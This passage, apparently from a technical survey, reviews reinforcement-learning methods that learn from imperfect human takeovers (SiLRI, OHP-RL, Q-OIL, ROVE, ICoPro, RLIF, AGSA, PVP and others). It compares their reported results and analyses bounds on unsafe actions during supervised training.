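SiLRI assumes that consistent human actions are good and inconsistent ones are bad. The supervisor who always drives the delivery robot at 0.4 metres per second is a counterexample. Their speed has a standard deviation of zero, so SiLRI applies its tightest limit. If speed is the only action, the tolerance is $c = 0.1$, which lets the agent's speed differ from the supervisor's by about 0.32 metres per second. The multiplier keeps rising whenever the agent exceeds 0.72 metres per second, however high the critic's value for 1 metre per second.

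The premise can also fail when a person is inconsistent without being wrong. Someone might grasp a cup sometimes from the left and sometimes from the right, and both grasps work. SiLRI is still right to loosen its limit in this case, because the average of two good grasps can be a bad one. High variance is a good sign that the average action is a poor target, regardless of how good the individual actions are, but low variance is much weaker evidence that the action is good.

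*OHP-RL* reports an experiment in which an operator trained a robot to move a sandbag. In one version, the operator used every takeover to steer the arm away from danger towards a safe region, instead of back towards the path for completing the task. SiLRI's success rate fell from 66% to 30% in that version. Its performance during training also became unstable, staying low for a long time, then jumping up and getting worse again.

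These corrections were useful for safety but misleading as examples of how to do the task. The experiment did not measure the operator's consistency, so it isn't a direct test of someone who makes the same mistake every time. Still, it shows that SiLRI's limit gives little protection when the corrections all serve a different goal from the agent's.

### OHP-RL: a direction instead of a target

With OHP-RL, the method that the same researchers propose, the sandbag success rate fell only from 68% to 52% when the operator steered towards safety. OHP-RL treats a takeover as a preference. The human's action $a_{\text{human}}$ was better than the proposal it replaced, $a_{\text{agent}}$, but it may not have been the best available. For the agent's current action $a$, the actor's loss gains the term

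$$g(s)\,\Big(\lVert a - a_{\text{human}}\rVert - \lVert a - a_{\text{agent}}\rVert\Big),$$

where $g(s)$ is a learned weight between 0 and 1.

For the drifting car at 0.8 metres, the human steered −0.5 after rejecting the agent's proposal of +0.1. The bracket is 0.6 if the agent still steers +0.1, and falls to −0.6 as its steering approaches −0.5. At −1.0, the bracket is still −0.6 ($0.5 - 1.1$). The loss is flat beyond the human's action, so the critic can determine how sharply the car turns. An ordinary cloning loss would pull the steering back to −0.5.

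The weight $g(s)$ works like a gradual Q-filter. For states in which the human took over, its training target is

$$\text{sigmoid}\big(Q(s,a_{\text{human}}) - Q(s,a)\big).$$

The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so the target rises smoothly with the critic's rating of the human's action. The target is zero for states in which the agent kept control, which makes the network less likely to apply the human's guidance where the human gave none.

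In practice, the critic can't change the target much. The task reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, so if the critic's values stay between 0 and 1, the target stays between 0.27 and 0.73. That avoids the Q-filter's abrupt switching, but it also prevents even an accurate critic from turning off a bad correction completely.

When the robot had to press a bell from above, replacing $g(s)$ with a constant 0.5 reduced success from 100% to 76%. Another version kept the learned weight but trained it towards 0.5 at takeovers instead of using the critic. It also reached 100%, although each press took 3.0 seconds instead of 2.4. The success rate therefore seems to depend mostly on allowing guidance to be weaker in some states than in others, while the critic mainly made the presses faster.

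### Q-OIL: a bonus for human actions

Because corrections were so unreliable in their human study, Teegavarapu and colleagues designed Q-OIL to use takeovers mainly as suggestions about what to try. It adds a small bonus $b$ to the reward for each step the human controls. This leads the agent to try actions like the human's more often and learn from the task reward whether they work.

#### Why one critic is not enough

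The PVP paper found that giving the agent a bonus when a human takes over can teach it to get into trouble, because TD learning passes the bonus back to the actions that led to the takeover.

Even a small bonus adds up. Suppose $b = 0.025$, the value Teegavarapu and colleagues used in simulation, with $\gamma = 0.99$. A human takes over for 40 steps, and the agent later learns to make the same movements. With one critic, the bonuses alone add

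$$0.025 \times \left(1 + 0.99 + \dots + 0.99^{39}\right) \approx 0.83$$

to the value of the first step. The mistake just before it gains 0.82. Completing the task is worth only 1, so getting into trouble can look almost as good as success.

Q-OIL avoids this with two critics. The task critic learns from the task reward alone, in the usual way. The optimistic critic adds the bonus on the steps the human controlled, but its target takes the estimate of the future from the task critic:

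$$y_{\text{opt}} = r + b\,I + \gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a').$$

Since $Q_{\text{task}}$ never includes a bonus, each human action gains exactly 0.025 and the step before the takeover gains nothing. Nearby states and actions can still gain a little, because networks generalise.

The actor follows the optimistic critic and also copies the human slightly:

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{opt}}(s,\pi(s))\big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(a_{\text{human}} \mid s)\big], \qquad \lambda \approx 0.1.$$

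The cloning term applies only to the steps the human controlled. In tests with real supervisors, the term made learning faster and less variable on the longer of two simulated tasks.

For the drifting car, steering −0.5 at 0.8 metres earns the bonus. Steering +0.1 at 0.3 metres gets neither RLIF's penalty nor PVP's positive value, so the task reward alone determines whether the agent should avoid it. This approach suits supervisors who step in only after progress has stalled.

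#### Changing the size of the bonus

Teegavarapu and colleagues first showed the problem in a 20-by-20 grid, where an agent had to move from a fixed start to a fixed goal while a noisy expert sometimes took over. With one critic, the bonus spread to every square the agent had visited and the agent got stuck, whereas with two critics, values rose steadily towards the goal.

They then varied the bonus from 0.01 to 0.5 on three simulated robot-arm tasks. The success rate stayed about the same across this range when they used two critics, but fell as the bonus grew when they used only one. The leakage argument predicts this pattern, so the result is good evidence for the second critic.

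The experiment is weaker evidence that the size of the bonus doesn't matter, because it measured only success, and success rates could stay high while the agent became slower. With $\gamma = 0.99$, success in 20 steps is worth 0.82 and success in 23 steps is worth 0.79, so a bonus of 0.025 can make a correction that wastes three steps look as good as the best action. A bonus of 0.5 would make up for more than 90 wasted steps, so the agent would prefer almost any correction that didn't ruin the attempt. The supervisor was also simulated, using the progress-aware model.

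#### Does the bonus fade away?

Teegavarapu and colleagues argue that Q-OIL needs no schedule. As the agent improves, people take over less often, bonus steps make up a shrinking share of the replay buffer, and the optimistic critic approaches the task critic. They conclude that the bonus doesn't bias the final policy.

A bonus on the human's actions works well when the corrections are good. If the agent later takes nearly the same action nine times, only one of the ten stored examples carries the bonus, and the critic's estimate includes about a tenth of it. But an agent that has found something better may stop taking the human's action. No new examples then dilute the bonus, and the critic will keep overestimating that action's value by up to the full bonus. This can happen even as bonus steps become a smaller share of the whole buffer, because the targets for the remaining ones don't change.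 With a bonus of 0.025, the remaining bias is small, which is a good reason to choose a value near the bottom of the tested range.

### When part of each takeover is bad

Q-OIL gives the same bonus to every step of a takeover, but with a humanoid robot, the first steps can be much worse than the rest. An operator in a motion-capture suit has to match the robot's pose, with no sense of touch, just as the robot is about to fail. Even skilled operators hesitate or pull the hand back before they make progress.

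*ROVE* divides each such episode into the robot's own attempt, the operator's adaptation and the recovery. It gives a reward of −1 for every step and −500 at the end of the adaptation stage, so the operator's clumsy start counts as part of the failure. The recovery can still have a high value.

A value network then learns from the mixture. With ordinary training, it would predict the average outcome, which bad teleoperation lowers. *ROVE* uses expectile regression, which penalises estimates more for being too low than for being too high. Suppose each step counts as −1, and half the recordings from some state finish in 20 more steps while half take 60. The average value is −40, but if underestimates count nine times as much as overestimates, the network learns −24. Compared with that estimate, a slow recovery looks worse than expected and a quick one only slightly better.

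*ROVE* trains a VLA with text labels, much as Physical Intelligence trained $\pi^*_{0.6}$. Physical Intelligence gave every human correction a positive label, but *ROVE* gives positive labels only to the 30% of action sequences that beat expectations by the most, whether the human or the robot performed them. Over three rounds of practice and takeovers, the robot's success rate at erasing a whiteboard rose from 45% to 80%.

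Moving the penalty from the end of the adaptation stage to the moment of takeover reduced the success rate from 65% to 50%, with other settings equal. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the difference is only three trials, but we would expect such a drop if the operator's hesitation had contaminated the recovery examples.

The optimistic estimate also has a weakness. If a clumsy movement happens to work once, the value network treats that outcome as achievable, and it can't distinguish luck from skill without more examples.

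### When the reward is wrong too

The Q-filter, OHP-RL, Q-OIL and *ROVE* all use the task reward to correct the human, which assumes that the reward describes what people want. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*. Their method, ICoPro, combines flawed corrections with a proxy reward, which only approximates the real goal. They hope the two are wrong in different states, so that each can make up for the other's mistakes.

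Nobody takes over in real time. The agent plays, and a person then reviews short clips and can replace an action with a better one. The agent trains on these corrections with a margin loss:

$$\max_a\big[Q(s,a) + \ell(a)\big] - Q(s,a_{\text{human}}).$$

Here $\ell(a)$ is zero for the human's action and a constant $C$ for every other action. The loss reaches zero, and stops affecting training, once the human's action scores at least $C$ higher than every other action. The agent then trains on the proxy reward with the margin loss still in place, and the cycle repeats. ICoPro also applies the margin loss to states that nobody has labelled, using the choices of an earlier copy of the network in place of a human's. This reduces the labelling work and keeps the policy from changing too abruptly. The method works only with a limited set of discrete actions, such as the buttons on a game controller.

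In a highway simulator and two Atari games, ICoPro performed well as long as fewer than a quarter of the corrections were random. When half were random, the agent did much better than the simulated labeller. But random mistakes are the easiest to overcome, because they point in different directions and partly cancel out. Jiang and colleagues also tested labellers who were worse at choosing both what to correct and how, and ICoPro still overcame their mistakes in most cases.

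Giving a critic the final say can go wrong when its reward omits something people want. In a test with real people on the submarine game Seaquest, they wanted the agent to rescue divers, but the proxy reward didn't properly credit rescues. With fewer than 500 human corrections, ICoPro's agent rescued an average of 3.2 divers per game, compared with 2.1 when the agent only cloned the same corrections. A Q-filter trained on that proxy reward could have discarded those corrections, because a critic that gives no credit for divers would assign a low value to a detour to pick one up. ICoPro's margin loss keeps the corrections regardless of the reward. However, it also keeps the human's mistakes, and Nair and colleagues warn that this kind of margin loss can prevent an agent from surpassing its demonstrator.

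## Which methods do best when the human expert is suboptimal?

No single method is consistently best. Agents that learn mainly by copying the expert, such as HG-DAgger's, usually get worse as the expert does, while several methods that evaluate what a correction achieves can produce agents far better than a poor expert. The ranking of those methods varies between papers, and the method a paper proposes almost always comes first. Tasks, budgets and supervisors also differ too much to compare scores across papers, so each comparison below comes from a single experiment.

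### Simulated experts of varying skill

Researchers can get experts of known quality by saving a policy at several points in its training and using the early versions as weak experts. Xue, Peng and colleagues did this to test TS2C, whose gate intervenes based on the expected reward of the agent's actions. A good, a medium and a poor expert each supervised agents on 100 scenes in MetaDrive, and the agents then drove alone on 50 new ones. With four random seeds per condition, TS2C's agents reached about the same performance within 200,000 steps with all three experts. Agents trained with EGPO, whose gate intervenes when the agent disagrees with the expert, did much worse with the medium and poor experts. So did agents trained with Importance Advising, an older method that gives the expert control where the choice of action matters most.

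EGPO beat TS2C at balancing a simulated pendulum, perhaps because an agent gains little by departing from the expert on that task. But EGPO struggled to train hopping and walking robots.

Luo and colleagues used much weaker experts to test RLIF, which penalises the agent's last action before each takeover. In the table below, 100 is the score of a strong reference policy. A simulated supervisor chose when to intervene, either by using a value function or at random.

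| Task and expert's own score | RLIF, value-based timing | RLIF, random timing | HG-DAgger | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating a pen, 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 | 78 |
| Rotating a pen, 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 | 9 |
| Walking, 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 | 58 |
| Walking, 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 | 12 |
| Hopping, 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 | 71 |
| Hopping, 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 | 20 |

An expert who could barely hop trained an agent to hop as well as the reference policy when the interventions were well timed. Luo and colleagues report that RLIF performed two to three times as well as the best DAgger variant on average. Their scores, averaged over expert levels, give smaller ratios of about 1.4 for the pen, 1.5 for walking and 2.1 for hopping. Imitation did better once, when a strong walking expert intervened at random with 85% probability at each step and HG-DAgger scored 113.

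Corrections from a weak expert could be worse than none. Cloning a fixed set of recordings, with nobody supervising, scored 54 on the pen task, 44 on walking and 65 on hopping. With the weakest expert, every version of DAgger and HG-DAgger scored lower.

The random-timing column shows how much RLIF depends on well-timed interventions. With random timing, RLIF did no better than HG-DAgger when using the weakest pen expert, and with the weakest walking expert its agent was only about as good as the expert. The hopping score of 75 is odd, because a penalty unrelated to the agent's actions can't teach it to hop. The starting data or something else in the set-up must have helped.

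#### The reward hidden in the supervisor

RLIF's agent never sees the task reward, but the value function used to decide when to intervene is trained on it. If the supervisor follows that function 95% of the time, the penalties are a slightly noisy signal, at every step, of whether the agent's action will earn less than the expert's. Human supervisors have no such function to consult. RLIF's agents performed worse as Luo and colleagues made the value function less accurate.

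Xue, An and Yan found the same dependence when they compared RLIF with AGSA, in which a trained gate calls the expert. They tested both on three simulated robots, with four seeds each. They describe the experts as performing at about 20%, 50% and 100% of the optimal level, but the levels varied by robot and were about 40%, 60% and 100% for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner.

On HalfCheetah, AGSA scored 83, 89 and 90 with the weak, medium and strong experts, for an average of 87. DAgger averaged 34, and RLIF averaged 16, well below the weakest expert. Xue, An and Yan attribute RLIF's failure to an inaccurate value function, which they trained on a fixed set of stored steps. On the hopping robot, AGSA averaged 94 and RLIF 92, so AGSA's large lead over RLIF depends on the task.

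RLIF's scores on the walking robot fell as the expert improved, from 115 with the weak expert to 70 with the medium one and 66 with the strong one. The last two scores had standard deviations above 35, so the trend could be noise, but Luo and colleagues had reported scores of about 100 or more at every expert level.

AGSA's simulated supervisor also relied on the reward. When Xue, An and Yan replaced the gate with an ensemble that needed no reward information, AGSA's average dropped from 87 to 22 on HalfCheetah and from 118 to 18 on walking, but stayed at 81 on hopping. The ensemble also changed when the expert stepped in, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop came from losing the reward information.

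These results also provide less independent evidence against DAgger than they seem to. DAgger's average scores for hopping and walking are identical to those in the RLIF paper at all three expert levels, so they appear to come from the same runs.

With a weak expert, lengthening AGSA's takeovers from four steps to ten cut its average score on the hopping task from 94 to 31. Xue, An and Yan suggest that longer takeovers give the agent less representative data and let a clumsy expert end the attempt. But the score with a strong expert also fell, to 36, so clumsiness can't be the main reason for the drop.

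#### Moderately weak experts

Teegavarapu and colleagues varied the quality of corrections on three simulated robot-arm tasks. Their worst experts completed 42%, 44% and 58% of attempts on the three tasks, and their best completed every attempt.

With perfect experts, most methods learned quickly, and HG-DAgger kept up with the rest. As the experts got worse, all the methods did worse, but Q-OIL, which treats human actions mainly as suggestions about what to try, declined the least. Its lead was largest with the weakest experts. Even those experts solved the task about half the time, so the test doesn't show how the methods compare with much weaker experts, like the hopeless ones in the RLIF paper.

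### Inexperienced drivers

In Xue, An and Yan's driving trial, the supervisors were students new to MetaDrive who faced added delays. Each method got 20,000 training steps and three runs, and the agents then drove alone on new roads.

AGSA's agents completed 40% of the test drives, RLIF's 19% and PVP's 17%. None of these methods used the simulator's reward, so AGSA's advantage came from how it used human input. However, AGSA collected more of that input, because people also judged the gate's requests and their own takeovers.

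The other automatic gates did worse than the students' own judgement. Agents trained with EnsembleDAgger, or with a network that imitated human takeovers, finished none of their test drives. Those trained with BCVA, which calls for help when its estimate of success is low, finished 6%. An inexperienced supervisor who watches constantly can therefore be better than a poor automatic gate.

AGSA's agents averaged 5.8 accidents (collisions or departures from the road) per test drive, compared with 3.9 for RLIF's, but they also got further before each drive ended. Per unit of reward, which mostly reflects speed and distance, the two methods had nearly equal accident rates. Even the best method failed on three drives out of five.

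### Robot operators and a moving target

*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* compares SiLRI, which copies people most closely where they are consistent, with HIL-SERL, ConRFT and HG-DAgger on real robot arms. The same person supervised every method on a given task, and training took 40 to 65 minutes. On opening a cabinet, SiLRI reached about 90% success after 15 minutes, while ConRFT took 25 minutes and HIL-SERL took 35.

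The researchers then tested four tasks under the original conditions and again with someone moving the object just as the robot reached for or pushed it. The table gives successes out of 15 under each condition.

| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | ConRFT | SiLRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a bin | 14 → 1 | 14 → 5 | 15 → 7 | 15 → 14 |
| Push a T-shaped block | 8 → 4 | 4 → 3 | 7 → 4 | 10 → 7 |
| Hang a decorative knot | 8 → 4 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 15 → 8 |
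| Pick up a spoon | 13 → 4 | 7 → 4 | 13 → 9 | 13 → 12 |

SiLRI got a perfect score on the knot task even though human operators found it hard. They often took a long time to get the soft knot onto a small hook, and their corrections were poor. HG-DAgger's success rate during training dropped to 40% as those corrections accumulated.

On the bin task, all four methods did almost equally well until the bin moved. HG-DAgger then failed 14 times out of 15, probably because it had learned only a narrow set of positions. SiLRI failed on the moved knot for a similar reason. The arm usually reached the knot but didn't close its gripper, which the researchers had trained by plain cloning.

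Only one experiment in the paper varies the operator's skill. A skilled operator needed 99 steps on average to push the T-shaped block into place, and an unskilled one needed 125. Each trained one agent with SiLRI and one with HG-DAgger. SiLRI averaged about 74% success over the last ten minutes. HG-DAgger averaged 63% at the end, and its lower confidence bound fell as low as 40%.

This is only a hint that SiLRI depends less on the operator, because the researchers ran each method just twice. The unskilled operator was also only about a quarter slower, and the researchers did not repeat the test with HIL-SERL or ConRFT.

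### Does a driver's skill matter?

In *Toward Human-in-the-loop AI*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2023) asked whether their method, Hug-DRL, needs skilled drivers. Hug-DRL combines a task reward with a cloning term that applies only when the critic assigns the human's action a higher value than the agent's. The term's weight grows with the difference in value and shrinks during training.

Ten licensed drivers who had practised on the simulator supervised one set of agents, and ten people without practice, half of them unlicensed, supervised another. During training, the agents' average reward was −0.21 with practised supervisors and −0.48 with unpractised ones. Wu and colleagues found no significant difference (p = 0.11) and concluded that their method does not require any particular skill from the supervisor.

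That conclusion is too strong. A non-significant result from 20 people doesn't show that skill makes no difference, and the observed gap favours the practised drivers. The p-value is also puzzling, because if the standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.17 describe differences between participants, an ordinary t-test would give a p-value of about 0.001.

The reward measured performance during training, when people did some of the driving, so part of the gap may reflect the drivers' own skill. In guided episodes, the average reward was −0.03 for the practised group and −0.46 for the unpractised group. But agents supervised by practised drivers also did better in episodes without guidance, averaging −0.26 compared with −0.49. Wu and colleagues tested only Hug-DRL in this way, so the experiment can't show whether it works better with novices than other methods.

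### Separating the reward from the handling of corrections

SiLRI beats HG-DAgger, but it also learns from a task reward, which would help even if every correction were perfect. The win alone therefore doesn't show that SiLRI handles bad corrections well. A cleaner test would give both methods the reward and change only how they use the human's input.

TS2C's poor results with an agreement-based gate come from one such test, since it still had the reward.

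Q-OIL provides another, because setting its bonus to zero turns it into BC+RL, an existing combination of behaviour cloning and reinforcement learning. Teegavarapu and colleagues compared the two on a real two-armed robot. Both methods started from the same pretrained vision-language-action model and learned small adjustments to its actions.

- **Putting a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack:** Q-OIL succeeded in 50% of 30 trials and BC+RL in none. The human controlled 18% of the training steps with Q-OIL and 25% with BC+RL.
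- **Pouring coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker:** Q-OIL succeeded in seven of ten trials and BC+RL in three. The human controlled 11% and 24% of the steps.

Both methods improved on the pretrained model at the first part of each task, picking up the bottle or handing over the test tube. They differed on the harder second part. This difference is good evidence that the bonus helps, at least for the backpack, but the results appear to come from one training run per method. The researchers also didn't vary the supervisor's skill.

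Wu and colleagues compared three ways of using human steps alongside a task reward. Ten practised drivers supervised all three. The average training reward was −0.65 for Hug-DRL, −0.81 for a version that stored human steps but didn't copy them, and −0.95 for a version that copied them with a fixed weight.

On new driving scenarios, Hug-DRL's agent completed every test. The agent that didn't copy the human completed 77%, and the one that copied with a fixed weight completed 65%. An agent trained with no human help completed 85%, so copying with a fixed weight seems to have done more harm than good. The percentages are consistent with 26 test drives per method. If so, the gap between 77% and 65% is only three drives. Hug-DRL's weight depends on both the critic and the stage of training, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

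SiLRI, HIL-SERL and ConRFT all receive the same kind of reward, so the type of reward can't explain SiLRI's lead over the other two. HIL-SERL doesn't copy people at all, so its failures on the knot may show that copying helps in a difficult search, rather than that SiLRI is good at recognising bad corrections. SiLRI's comparison with its own fixed-weight version is more direct evidence. The fixed-weight version got worse as flawed corrections accumulated, but the comparison covers only the bin task.

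### The experiments side by side

| Methods and task | Expert | Training budget | Access to task reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TS2C and EGPO, simulated driving | Simulated: good, medium and poor | About 200,000 steps, 4 seeds | TS2C requires it | TS2C about equal with all three experts; EGPO much worse with the medium and poor ones |
| RLIF and DAgger variants, pen, walking and hopping | Simulated: scores from 10 to 110 | Repeated rounds of data collection | RLIF, through the supervisor's timing | RLIF averaged 78, 104 and 109; the best DAgger variant 54, 67 and 51 |
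| AGSA, RLIF and DAgger, HalfCheetah | Simulated: about 40%, 60% and 100% of optimal | Up to 100,000 expert steps, 4 seeds | AGSA and RLIF, through the simulated supervisor | AGSA 87, RLIF 16, DAgger 34 |
| AGSA, RLIF and PVP, simulated driving | Inexperienced students, with added delays | 20,000 steps, 3 runs | None | AGSA 40%, RLIF 19%, PVP 17% |
| SiLRI, HIL-SERL, ConRFT and HG-DAgger, hanging a knot | One operator | 65 minutes | All except HG-DAgger | SiLRI 100%, HG-DAgger 53%, the others 0% |
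| SiLRI and HG-DAgger, pushing a block | One skilled and one unskilled operator | 60 minutes, one run per operator | SiLRI | SiLRI about 74%, HG-DAgger 63% |
| Q-OIL, BC+RL, HG-DAgger, HIL-SERL and RLIF, simulated arm | Four people | 8,000 or 12,000 steps | All except HG-DAgger and RLIF | Q-OIL best; HIL-SERL and RLIF failed to learn |
| Q-OIL and BC+RL, two-armed robot | Human supervisor, skill not varied | Apparently one run each | Both | 50% and 0% on the backpack; 70% and 30% on pouring |
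| Hug-DRL, simulated driving | Ten practised and ten unpractised people | 500 episodes | Yes | Training reward of −0.21 and −0.48 |

### Why the results conflict

#### PVP's drop from 86% to 17%

PVP completed 85.7% of test drives in its own study and 17% in AGSA's. Both teams used MetaDrive and a keyboard, so the controls don't explain the difference. Several other things changed:

- AGSA's study gave PVP 20,000 steps, half as many as the original.
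- PVP's original supervisor was a skilled driver, while AGSA's were novices coping with delays.
- PVP's original score came from the best saved version of the agent.
- A different team ran the method, and may have set it up differently.

PVP treats every human action as worth copying, so poor drivers should make it perform worse. But nobody ran it for 20,000 steps with a good driver or for 40,000 with a poor one, so the study can't show how much of the drop in PVP's success rate was due to poor drivers. They may not be the main cause, because HACO's success rate was also much lower in PVP's paper than in HACO's own.

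Behaviour cloning, trained on 30,000 steps of human driving, scored about 7% in both the PVP and AGSA studies. The test roads were therefore probably similarly hard, unless Xue, An and Yan took the figure from the earlier PVP paper.

#### A knot that ConRFT could and couldn't hang

ConRFT hung a decorative knot in every test trial in its own paper, but in none of the 15 trials in the SiLRI paper. The robot had many more ways to fail in the SiLRI tests. Objects could be up to 30 centimetres away in each direction, compared with less than 10 in the earlier studies, and the researchers put no limits on how the arm could rotate.

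They say a restricted workspace is crucial for HIL-SERL and ConRFT, whose critics need more of the robot's own experience near the target than they get when a person rescues the robot whenever it strays. SiLRI and HG-DAgger need the restriction less because copying people already steers the arm towards places where people go. An engineer who can restrict the robot to a small area might therefore see much less benefit from SiLRI.

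#### HG-DAgger's early lead

To the researchers' surprise, HG-DAgger did better than the reinforcement-learning methods for the first ten minutes of SiLRI's experiments. HG-DAgger can use a correction immediately, whereas the critic in a reinforcement-learning method first has to learn which actions lead to success. But HG-DAgger has no way to discard bad corrections, so they accumulate as training continues.

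Which method does best can therefore depend on how long the experiment runs. In Q-OIL's trial with four people, HG-DAgger learned something useful within the 8,000 to 12,000 steps allowed, while HIL-SERL and RLIF failed. Those steps take 13 to 20 minutes at HIL-SERL's usual ten steps a second. In its own paper, HIL-SERL needed at least an hour on every task where it reached 100% success.

The short budget was realistic if human time is scarce, and Q-OIL succeeded within it. A second experiment used a single-armed real robot, with one operator and up to 10,000 steps per task. Q-OIL's success rates were also 10–50% higher than those of the competing methods there, with almost 30% less human effort. HIL-SERL again failed to learn in that time, and for one task the researchers gave the competing methods extra steps so that there would be some successes to report. Neither experiment shows which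 method would be best after several hours.

RLIF may also have performed worse in the trial with four people because real supervisors tend to step in when progress stalls, not in response to the single action that RLIF penalises.

#### Researchers testing their own methods

HIL-SERL, ConRFT, PVP and RLIF each did well in the paper that introduced it and badly in at least one later comparison. The same is true of SiLRI, which did worse than OHP-RL in the OHP-RL paper.

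A paper's own method can come out ahead without anyone having run an unfair test, because researchers know their own method's settings best and naturally choose tasks that show the problem it solves. The SiLRI team took some precautions, using the same networks and settings for SiLRI, HIL-SERL and HG-DAgger, and the original code for ConRFT. But a supervisor who knows which method is running can still intervene more carefully for one than another. Wu and colleagues guarded against that by not telling participants which algorithm they were supervising.

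None of these papers tests any two of TS2C, AGSA, SiLRI and Q-OIL against each other, so we don't know how they would rank with the same supervisor, task and budget.

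## Does intervention make training safe, and what does it teach the agent about supervision?

A supervisor who can take over at any moment should prevent many of the accidents an agent would otherwise have while it learns. The number depends on how often the supervisor misses a danger and how well they drive after taking over. Peng and colleagues use both factors to bound what can go wrong while PVP trains.

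### A bound on violations

Call an action a violation if the human would not want it, such as steering into another car. A violation can reach the world in two ways:

- The agent has control and chooses an unwanted action, and the human fails to step in. This happens on at most a share $\kappa$ of all steps.
- The human has control and makes the mistake themselves. If they have control for a share $\psi$ of steps and err on at most a share $\epsilon$ of those, this adds at most $\epsilon\psi$.

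The chance of a violation at an average step is therefore at most $\kappa + \epsilon\psi$. The discounts add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the expected discounted number of violations under the behaviour policy satisfies

$$S_{\pi_b} \le \frac{\kappa + \epsilon\psi}{1-\gamma}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $\kappa = 0.001$, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$.

| Stage of training | Intervention rate $\psi$ | Human's own errors, $\epsilon\psi$ | Bound | Share due to missed dangers |
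|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.60 | 17% |
| Middle | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.20 | 50% |
| Late | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.12 | 83% |

Once takeovers are rare, the supervisor's alertness matters much more than their driving. In the late stage, halving $\epsilon$ lowers the bound from 0.12 to 0.11, while halving $\kappa$ lowers it to 0.07.

In practice $\kappa$ also changes during training, because it depends on both the agent and the supervisor. If the agent does something unwanted on one step in 100 and the supervisor misses a tenth of those, $\kappa$ is 0.001. If the agent then becomes ten times safer, but the supervisor gets bored and starts to miss half, $\kappa$ only halves, to 0.0005.

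The formal assumption about $\epsilon$ is also weaker than the proof requires. It averages the human's error rate over every state visited in training, including those where the agent was driving, but the proof depends on the error rate during takeovers. That rate is probably higher because people take over in difficult states. If all of a driver's 1% average error fell within the 10% of steps they controlled, they would be wrong on 10% of those steps, and their mistakes would add 0.01 to the sum instead of 0.001.

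### Crash counts

Peng and colleagues counted crashes during training in the MetaDrive driving simulator. The human supervisors in the runs below all used a keyboard. PPO, SAC (Soft Actor-Critic) and TD3 trained without a supervisor.

| Method | Training steps | Crashes | Crashes per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1,000,000 | 24,340 | 24.3 |
| SAC | 1,000,000 | 2,760 | 2.8 |
| TD3 | 1,000,000 | 1,740 | 1.7 |
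| HACO | 40,000 | 130 | 3.3 |
| PVP | 40,000 | 77 | 1.9 |
| IWR | 45,000 | 52 | 1.2 |
| HG-DAgger | 51,000 | 56 | 1.1 |
| Human driving alone | 30,000 | 39 | 1.3 |

Peng and colleagues take PVP's low crash totals as evidence that human involvement makes training safer. Per step, however, PVP crashed slightly more often than TD3. Most of its advantage in total crashes comes from needing one twenty-fifth as many steps. Having fewer total crashes still matters if each one wrecks a car. SAC's agent completed 82% of test drives, close to PVP's 86%, but had 36 times as many crashes during training. The per-step comparison is somewhat unfair to PVP, because the averages for SAC and TD3 include hundreds of thousands of steps after the agents had learned to drive.

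Roughly three-quarters of PVP's crashes may have come from dangers that the supervisor missed or noticed too late. The supervisor had control 37% of the time, so if they crashed as often during takeovers as when driving alone, they would account for about 0.5 crashes per 1,000 steps, leaving another 1.4. Using a keyboard probably added to the crashes, since PVP's run with a steering wheel had only 12.

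None of this measures how safe the agent is by itself. In test drives without a supervisor, PVP's agent averaged 0.90 crashes per drive, while TD3's agent averaged 0.47 and the human averaged 0.39.

#### EGPO's guarantee

EGPO's gate compares the agent's action with a simulated expert's policy at every step, so it can't get distracted. Its bound therefore has no $\kappa$. Peng, Li and colleagues instead assume that the expert takes an unsafe action with probability at most $\epsilon$ in any state, and derive

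$$\hat V \le \epsilon\left[\frac{1 + 1/\eta}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma K_\eta}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right],$$

where $\hat V$ is the expected discounted number of unsafe steps in training, $\eta$ is the gate's threshold and $K_\eta$ is the size of the largest set of actions that the gate allows in any state. The $1/\eta$ comes from the overlap between allowed and unsafe actions. The expert chooses every allowed action with a probability density of at least $\eta$, so if many of them were unsafe, the expert would itself be unsafe too often.

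The guarantee is loose. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, $\gamma = 0.99$, $\eta = 0.05$ and $K_\eta = 1$, it allows 12 unsafe steps, compared with 0.1 if the expert did all the driving. The proof also assumes that the agent's probability density never exceeds 1, but a density over continuous actions such as steering angles can exceed 1, unlike the probability of a discrete action.

EGPO did much better than its bound. Crashes in training stayed close to zero, below the expert's own rate, and rose when Peng, Li and colleagues substituted experts that completed only 60% or 30% of drives. They also ran a small trial in which a person supervised training on a single map, and supervision reduced both the total number of crashes and the crash rate. The supervised agent had about six crashes in 15,000 steps, or 0.4 per 1,000. Two algorithms designed to limit crashes without a supervisor had 1.4 and 2.4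 per 1,000 and trained for more than ten times as long.

### Training a blocker to replace the human

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues set the stricter goal of training an agent without a single catastrophe. A human overseer checks each proposed action before the agent takes it. If the action would be catastrophic, the overseer replaces it with a safe one and the agent receives a penalty. The researchers then train a classifier, the Blocker, on the overseer's decisions, and it takes over the job permanently.

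They tested this on three Atari games, choosing one outcome in each to count as a catastrophe:

- **Pong:** moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen.
- **Space Invaders:** shooting the player's own defensive barriers.
- **Road Runner:** losing a life on the first level.

A human watched a slowed-down game for about 4.5 hours, and the Blocker then supervised 12 to 24 hours of training at full speed. Agents trained without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game, while those trained with it caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also stopped an agent that Saunders and colleagues had trained to seek out the forbidden zone.

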